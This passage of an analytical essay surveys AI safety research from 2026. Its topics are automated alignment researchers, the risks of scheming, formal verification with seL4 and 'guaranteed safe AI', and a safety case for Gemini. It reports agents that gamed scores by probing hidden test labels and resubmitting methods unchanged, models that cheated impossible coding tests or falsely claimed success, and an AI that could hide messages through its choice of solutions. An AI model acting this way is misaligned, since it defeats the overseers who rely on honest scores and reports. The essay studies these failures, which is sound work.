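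The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others recovered the hidden test labels one at a time by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating but had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught.

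This is about as well specified as a research problem gets, with a fixed input, a fixed output and a formula for the score. Some methods still met the specification without having anything to do with supervising a smarter AI. People could spot them because they knew what the score was for. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

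### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a task closer to what AI companies do before they release a model. Each agent had to retrain a small open model so that it showed less of one kind of bad behaviour without becoming less capable. Three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios, measured each behaviour. For benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new training covers:

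closed(*b*) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score, "safety headroom closed", is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, where an ordinary average would give it 63%. A method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

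Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper describing its method and submitted the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use benchmark data. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best results were:

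| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
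| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues compared these results with 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

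The size of the agents' advantage depends a lot on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The people also had to submit an idea without seeing its score, whereas the agents could try around 150 methods and keep the best, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They think people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

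Because the agents could have learned to satisfy only the particular benchmarks they were given, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure secret from them. The top method improved the model on all ten. The method for deception, found on a model with about 2 billion parameters, also worked on one 4.5 times as large. Across all the methods, the largest increase in model size tested was 4.7 times. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that tries to bring out bad behaviour in conversation. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in audits of one, three and five turns.

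These are serious checks, and Petri is the best of them because nobody had used it to choose the methods. Chen and colleagues also found that results from optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise. A task with one measure would have been easier to specify but would have produced worse research.

A later experiment is closer to Leike's plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, this result is weaker evidence about behaviour in general than the main experiment, where Petri was an outside check.

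A monitor looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts and found it in 39. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one of them called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so a kind of cheating it tends to overlook could have passed all three stages.

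### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Chen and colleagues argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. They are responding to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction they credit to Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people find it hard to define what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether there is one in a picture. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement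 is also systematically wrong.

They think alignment research has many of these because developers can't directly measure what they care about. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers instead study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, and smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how far the results apply to the AI the company wants to release. In the August experiment, the score was crisp, but a person had to judge that the benchmarks measured deception, and that less deception by a small model in a test was evidence of how a much larger one would behave in use.

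A crisp task can also contain many small judgements. An agent that writes tests for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

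The argument applies even if the agents aren't scheming. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice. Agents also produce far more work than people can check carefully. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they may not come to light until a dangerous system has been released.

This argument is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often such errors survive review. They grant that human research also has systematic errors. Their evidence from existing models shows that agents sometimes try to appear to do good work instead of doing it, but people caught the dishonesty in these cases, so they don't show that agents can avoid detection. For example, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time,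 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

### Five good results with one flaw

Even if every piece of research is sound, somebody has to combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

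A smaller example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose developers start with a 20% chance that their new model is scheming, and run five studies. A model that isn't scheming always gets a favourable result. A scheming model gets one in a quarter of studies, by luck. All five results are favourable. If *q* is the probability that a scheming model would get five favourable results, then by Bayes' rule

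P(scheming, given five favourable results) = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If the studies are independent, *q* = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the five studies share a flaw. Perhaps they all assume that the model can't tell a study from ordinary use. If it can, a scheming model behaves well in all five. Then

*q* = 0.9 × (1/4)⁵ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

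and the chance of scheming is about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher.

The developers might know about the flaw and try to allow for it in each study separately. A scheming model gets a favourable result in a single study with probability 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325, so they would raise 0.325 to the fifth power.

| How the developers combine the results | *q* | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
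| They ignore the flaw and assume independence | 0.001 | 1 in 4,100 |
| They correct each study but assume independence | 0.0036 | 1 in 1,100 |
| They count the flaw once, as shared | 0.101 | **1 in 41** |

In the second row, the conclusion is badly wrong even though every study's error rate is exactly right. Developers who had decided to release the model at any figure below 1 in 1,000 would release it.

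After ten or even fifty favourable results of the same kind, the chance of scheming is still about 1 in 41, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the case where the shared assumption is false. Halving the chance that this assumption is false, from 10% to 5%, would lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 80. So a company with thousands of automated researchers could produce many favourable results and learn very little, while one study of whether the model can recognise a test would be more informative than all of them.

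The numbers are invented, and most of the difficulty is that real developers wouldn't know the 10%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from people who write and review safety cases, who have proposed diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which. A diagram can only include dependencies that someone has thought of. Combining evidence from a few key papers instead of hundreds would be simpler, but developers would have to trust whoever chose the papers, which in a large automated programme would probably be an agent. Agents with the same weights and training may also make the same mistakes.

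### Judging the work or the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Reviewers can read an AI's paper and look for mistakes, perhaps with AI help. They can also study the AI that wrote it, by testing how it behaves on work they can check and asking whether it will behave the same way on work they can't. Similarly, a patient who can't check a diagnosis can find out where the doctor trained and how earlier patients did.

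Wentworth appealed to the process when he said that human authors can see how they reached their conclusions. Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can learn to trust an AI's process too. He thinks behavioural experiments can be very powerful even if nobody understands the AI's internal workings, provided the AI isn't scheming. A scheming AI might do good work whenever it expects a check, in which case its record on easy tasks would be little evidence of how it will do on hard ones. It might also hold back good research it could have done.

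Carlsmith also divides research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up or down, as with both groups of Claude agents. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category and thinks people have a good record of judging it. In conceptual research, they can't run an experiment or check a proof, so they have to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future. People have a much weaker record of judging this kind of research.

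Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Agents could run a huge number of experiments on how AI systems generalise, how to detect scheming and how well AI assistance helps human reviewers. People would still help check the results, though they might step in only when they saw a problem. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, but warns that it could also fail for mundane reasons, such as a company not giving it enough time or computing power.

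A study by Wen and colleagues, including Leike, who is now at Anthropic, makes a similar case for optimism. They conclude that automated research is already practical on problems with a measurable outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. The problem they gave the agents is also part of their argument, because if agents find a general way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model, people could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to plan research projects.

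Leike's case is stronger than it was in 2022, when he had to ask readers to imagine the ideas of a future language model. Agents now find methods that work, at a few dollars an hour, and some of those methods pass tests that the agents never saw. But these results don't establish that the approach works for fuzzy tasks. Wen and colleagues needed the correct labels, which they had hidden from the agents, to compute the gap recovered. Nobody has the correct labels for a fuzzy task that people judge badly, so a method that scored 0.97 on chatbot preferences could score high or low there, and nobody could compute the score.

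Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to narrow this gap. Researchers could have non-experts supervise agents on tasks that only experts can judge, then have the experts mark the results. They could also give agents the early notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether the agents reach conclusions that held up. Both tests make a fuzzy task partly crisp by finding someone who knows the answer. Neither covers questions that no expert can answer yet, but good results on many of these tests would make it more reasonable to trust the agents on the next task.

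### What a complete list of tasks would settle

If Ought's prize had succeeded completely, and someone had written a specification with worked instances for every task in an alignment research programme, developers could test which of the tasks AI systems can already do and how fast that is changing. Two people who disagree about "automating alignment research" could point to the entry they disagree about. If most entries were like the one about background knowledge, where the authors couldn't say what a good output was, that would be a reason to doubt the plan.

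The list would not show that doing all the tasks makes the next model safe. In Zave and Jackson's terms, each entry is a specification, while the requirement is that the next model doesn't pursue goals of its own. The two are connected only by assumptions about the proxies, for example that a model that is honest in tests is honest elsewhere. Someone could add "decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model" to the list, with all the evidence as input and a probability as output. The entry would have the right format, but its 20 worked instances would have to come from past decisions about much weaker models, and for most of those a wrong answer did little harm.

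Nobody could have written the whole list of tasks at the start, because the research in Leike's plan is meant to find methods that people haven't thought of, and some of the tasks will be about those methods. It would have been unfair to expect him to specify them in 2022. But the release decision comes up in every round, including the first, so a company that follows this plan can say now who will make that decision, which assumptions all of its evidence shares, and what result would make it hold the model back.

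## Formal proof: the seL4 kernel and proposals for provably safe AI

Nobody could have specified a whole alignment research programme in advance, but engineers have written down everything that some smaller systems should do and then proved that the systems do it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that act in the world.

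A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Every other program depends on it, so one mistake can let a program read or overwrite another program's data. The seL4 kernel is small because its designers moved as much as they could, including almost all device drivers, into ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code does what its specification requires, and had a computer check every step of the proof.

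### What the proof connects

The top layer is the abstract specification. For every request that a program can make to the kernel, it states what should happen, down to the format of the request and the errors that can come back, but not how the kernel should do it. The part that decides which program runs next is very short. The kernel may do either of two things:

- pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready to run, and switch to it;
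- switch to the idle thread, which does nothing.

On its own, this allows a kernel that idles forever, much as an incomplete specification for sorting allows a program that always returns an empty list. The second layer, the executable specification, rules that out by giving threads priorities and time slices. The third layer is the C code.

One layer "refines" another if the upper layer allows everything the lower one can do. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. For each proof they defined which states of the two layers match, and showed that no step can break the match. If *s* is a state of the lower layer and σ a state of the upper one:

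- if σ matches *s*, and the lower layer can move from *s* to *s*′, then the upper layer can move from σ to some σ′ that matches *s*′.

The proof places no limits on what the programs running on the kernel can do, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and an attacker can't take control of it with any request.

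The abstract specification took about four person-months to write, and the kernel about 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could use. Student projects and other use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began checking it in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

The proof also exposed mistakes in the specifications. While connecting the top two layers, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these related to design bugs. So even experts working on a small, well-understood system didn't get the formal specification right the first time.

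### What stays outside the proof

Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the handling of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. For some types of processor, the project has since extended the proof to the binary code they run. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still depend on about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors being correct, and on hardware that works as specified and that nobody has tampered with. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the project warns that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

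The project considers this list a strength, because people who want to trust the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code. That seems right, since the items are assumptions about the environment, and the engineers who taught the Warsaw accident had to reconstruct such assumptions afterwards.

Klein and colleagues also answer an imaginary cynic's objection that the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They agree, but reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about. This is a good answer for a kernel, since the specification describes most of what users want a kernel to do.

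### Properties that compare two runs

Suppose a hospital runs two programs on one computer. One handles patients' records and the other is connected to the internet, and the hospital wants no information to pass from the first to the second. The table shows two candidate systems for a simplified version in which the secret is either 0 or 1.

| Secret | Public input | Public output of system A | Public output of system B |
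|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Nothing is wrong with an output of 5 or an output of 6. System B leaks the secret, but this shows only when somebody compares its two rows. The requirement is therefore about pairs of runs:

- for all runs *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* have the same public input, they have the same public output.

The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, and a system has the property if all its runs are acceptable. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of runs. A single input-output pair can't show whether a system keeps a secret, so a critic who insists on a list of acceptable outputs for each input is asking for a format that can't express confidentiality.

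In 2013 seL4's developers proved a hyperproperty of the kernel's C code: if the owner configures the kernel as the proof requires, programs in separate partitions can exchange information only through channels the owner has allowed. The earlier proof didn't guarantee this because its specification left some choices open, such as which ready thread to run. A kernel could run one thread when a secret is 0 and another when it is 1. Each choice meets the specification, but together they reveal the secret, so the developers had to remove such open choices from the specification. Their proof still doesn't cover timing, so a program may learn something from how long an operation takes.

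People want some hyperproperties from AI systems too. A model that screens job applications should give the same answer if the applicant's sex changes and nothing else does. Developers also want a model to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which was the assumption behind all five studies in the earlier example about scheming.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to the effects that an AI has on the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how each output the AI might produce would affect the world. A safety specification defines which of these effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

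The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands. In one version, it must supply a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple program called a gatekeeper blocks the action unless the proof is valid. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people can trust the gatekeeper without trusting the AI.

seL4's specification stops at the edge of the machine. Without a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, when they often care about how outcomes do. The world model is where the environment assumptions go, in a form that a computer can reason about. The proposal allows for different grades of each component:

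| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with the assumptions implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in every context (7) |
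| Verifier (0 to 10) | No measured guarantee | A tool that keeps looking for inputs that make the system fail (4) | A proven bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier of at least grade 8, which can report after a limited time how much remains unchecked. In its treatment of other programs, seL4 comes close to the highest grade of world model, because its proof allows for any behavior by them. This works because the kernel controls everything those programs can access, but an AI that gives medical advice has no such control over its patients.

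A strong verifier doesn't make up for a weak world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an AI which provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, this comes to about 92% after a day, 55% after a week and 7% after 30 days. The system may do much better, because an error in the model needn't cause any harm, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

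### What "dangerous" would have to mean

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA with whatever sequence its user types in, and a few sequences could start an epidemic. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes stronger claims than the later proposal. Under its plan, such machines would not run without a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues include this among their worked examples. Their specification requires the machine to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that are good for human health and flourishing. Their world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The example has the same three headings as the rest of the proposal, but its specification is written in ordinary English and its world model only names a science that nobody has finished.

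A formal version would define a set *D* of dangerous sequences and require that the machine never make anything in *D*. The simplest definition of *D* is a list of known pathogens, which is easy to check but also easy to get around. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 4.5 billion that differ in at most three. The machine could reject anything similar to an entry on the list, but similarity is only a proxy for danger, since one change can disable a virus while many others have no effect. A user could also order harmless-looking pieces and join them, so the definition would have to account for past orders, including orders from other machines.

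A definition based on effects wouldn't need a list, but it would need a model of the biology involved. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests one in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that to show a virus can't infect a human, it is enough to model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of the cell's membrane, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

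Ammann doesn't need this test to be exact. It can reject some harmless sequences as long as it rejects all the harmful ones, which she calls a sound overapproximation. If *B* is the set that the machine rejects, the test is sound when

*D* ⊆ *B*,

meaning that every dangerous sequence is among the rejected ones. Ammann admits that hers would also reject some useful gene therapies. She therefore suggests building up a store of antibodies against the proteins that the test flags, and refusing to make only those for which no antibody is possible. She also says that all this is beyond current capabilities.

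Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a machine that makes nothing is sound. The hard part is finding a *B* that leaves out enough useful sequences and proving that it contains all of *D*. That proof needs a definition of *D*, and Ammann's test fits "can infect a human" much more closely than "dangerous". A toxin can be dangerous without infecting anyone, and a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy a harvest.

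Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this sort of proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Steve Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had certainly not proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. With *W* for the board's list, the argument is:

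- specification: the machine makes a sequence only if it is in *W*;
- assumption: nothing in *W* is dangerous;
- requirement: the machine makes nothing dangerous.

This is a good specification because a stranger can test it and it doesn't mention danger. The assumption now contains the biological judgments, which a board can make one sequence at a time. Engineers would also have to stop people from tampering with the machine, and Omohundro suggests sensors that make it erase its cryptographic keys when somebody opens it.

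However, Omohundro's reply doesn't cover the worked example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-authored. In that example, an AI can automatically test whether a given sequence is safe by verifying whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. His reply does fit machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which the paper lists among its easy early applications.

### Dickson's objections

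The most detailed criticism of these proposals is Andrew Dickson's "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), which Ammann's post answers point by point. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people most are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on part of the landing system for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They proved that the design was free of certain faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

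He doubts that anyone will soon have a world model good enough for biology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years. Simulating a body would also require initial measurements, and when Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and a model that allows for uncertainty doesn't need complete measurements. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was too hard to model properly, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot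 won 13 of its 29 matches against people. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for playing table tennis, but not how anyone would prove a limit on the model's errors. Ammann notes that the robot's developers had no such limit.

Dickson also expects any guarantees to hold only for short periods, which fits the arithmetic above. Ammann thinks short periods may be enough. A powerful controller could run a system while a simpler backup controller stands ready, and the verifier would check only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. That design is sensible for an electrical grid, which can have a safe state to return to, but it wouldn't help much if the harm were false information that a million people had already read.

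Dickson and Agustín Martínez Suñé also disagreed about how strong the guarantees have to be. Dickson wrote that supporters mostly hope to prove failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé objected that the 2024 proposal explicitly allows bounds on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that for the most important threats, the bound would have to be practically zero, since a DNA machine that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is useless. He is right about that machine, but engineers in other fields work with very small probabilities of disaster, and a proven bound of one in a billion would be a major achievement.

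Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, because someone might have altered a chip or built in a back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular device, and agrees that buyers would then need hardware they could trust. The seL4 proof has the same gap, since it assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

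### Where the proposal is meant to apply

Ammann says the approach won't produce safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems, and for replacing buggy software with verified software. She hopes that many such narrow applications would together provide wide protection.

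Hatfield-Dodds found this frustrating and wrote in a comment under her post that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but appeal to the need for rigorous guarantees about advanced AI when they argue that it is important. Bensinger had made much the same complaint about alignment plans that are strong or weak depending on the objection. Hatfield-Dodds granted that the two claims often come from different people, but he called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters had not promised major projects so soon.

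He also said that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system while it runs. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

Ammann also addresses the worry that an AI might hide a message in its solutions. If 1,024 solutions meet the specification, the AI can convey ten bits through its choice among them, just as a kernel that may pick any thread can leak a secret through its choice. She would therefore require a second proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the AI could still signal through how long it takes, a loophole that seL4's proof also leaves open. Most useful tasks also have many good solutions, so a specification that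 allows only one would have to contain many arbitrary choices.

The largest public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the programme aims to help people use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper that understands the consequences of an AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits "for a given application". ARIA wants the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. According to Ammann, by early 2025 it was paying researchers to develop a language for writing world models that include several kinds of uncertainty. A success in one domain would answer the charge of vaporware, but would not show how widely the method applies.

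Hatfield-Dodds had already offered a bet on something much smaller, a lock that provably nobody could pick. The lock was one of the possible projects discussed in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). He bet that nobody would attempt it, that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick it. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was keen to accept. Other people then asked what "pick a lock" meant, and whether it would count if a robot arm took the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and used it. One commenter thought they should leave the definition to an arbiter rather than try to settle it before making the bet, since finding a definition without holes was a large part of what the bet was about.

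### When the proof is the easy part

Proving seL4 correct took about 60 times as much work as writing its abstract specification. That ratio is changing quickly. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems' success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When they had to write the program as well as the proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

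A year later, AI could help prove much harder things. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, so a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

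The statement they proved is much shorter. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum is finite, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers in a standard way:

- for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

To accept the result, people had to trust the program that checks the steps and make sure that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to read all 17 million lines. Checking the statement still takes some care, because authors can define their own notation in Lean, and a familiar-looking line could stand for something else. But mathematicians had agreed on how to state the hypothesis for more than a century and a half before anyone could prove it.

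Suppose an AI could prove any true statement in an afternoon, and a hospital asked it to prove that the hospital's diagnostic system does no harm. Joseph Halpern, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, helped develop a formal definition under which an action harms people if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. If the system fails to recommend a treatment and the patient gets worse, it did no harm if the default is what happens to untreated patients, but it did harm the patient if the default is the care a competent doctor would have given. The AI could prove both results, but the hospital would still have to choose the default.

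Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to help with that choice by having it look for cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, as the two defaults do here. People can then see the difference before anyone builds the system, but they still have to choose between the answers, and they may not agree.

It is fair to ask anyone who promises a proof for a formal specification, because a proof has to establish a stated property. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, so they should be able to write down the theorem for at least one of the dangers they want to prevent. They can nearly do this for the DNA machine with a list of permitted sequences. Engineers who want to verify an electrical grid's controller can write down limits on voltage and frequency, and critics can dispute those limits.

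Asking for a formal specification from someone who promises no proof often amounts to asking for the solution. A formal definition of "dangerous" that covered every DNA sequence would require much of the biology that the project is supposed to produce. A specification of the highest grade, which would include everything people might want, would have to settle most of ethics. A critic can still ask such a planner which parts of the plan could be formally specified today and who will judge the rest. For the DNA machine, the lock on the list could be formally specified, and the board that writes the list will judge the rest.

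## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its external review

In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear power station or an oil platform has to make a safety case, which is an argument that the risks are acceptable rather than a proof of safety. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outsiders reviewed it in 2026 and listed what they would have needed to judge it properly.

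### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pilots can use reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is on the ground". Evidence is a record of something measured or observed, such as bench tests of the A320's braking logic. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the A320, the argument might have been that the tests show the reversers unlock when both shock absorbers have compressed, and that both always compress when the aircraft lands.

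A defeater is a doubt that would overturn one of these steps. "In a crosswind, one wheel may touch down well before the other" is a defeater because it gives a reason to think the claim is false. "The engineers tested the logic with simulated signals, not real landings" is also a defeater, but it weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Whoever writes a safety case must answer each defeater or explain why they accept the remaining risk.

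*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases suit regulators who set goals rather than prescribe specific measures. If a regulator tells an oil company exactly which valves to fit, an inspector can easily check compliance, but the rule doesn't protect against hazards the regulator didn't foresee, and a company that has fitted the valves has no legal reason to look for such hazards. British regulators mostly require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The measures needed differ between platforms, so each company has to argue that it has done enough. Offshore operators have had to write safety cases since 1992.

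In Zave and Jackson's terms, the rule about valves is a specification, the goal is a requirement, and the safety case contains the company's satisfaction argument.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented their case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They didn't try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good aims, which would be much harder. Their top claim is that the model, in the setting where the company uses it, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Two claims support it:

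- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Write *H* for "the model could cause severe harm", *T* for top human-level stealth and *A* for basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

- if *H*, then *T* and *A*;
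- not *T*, or not *A*;
- therefore, not *H*.

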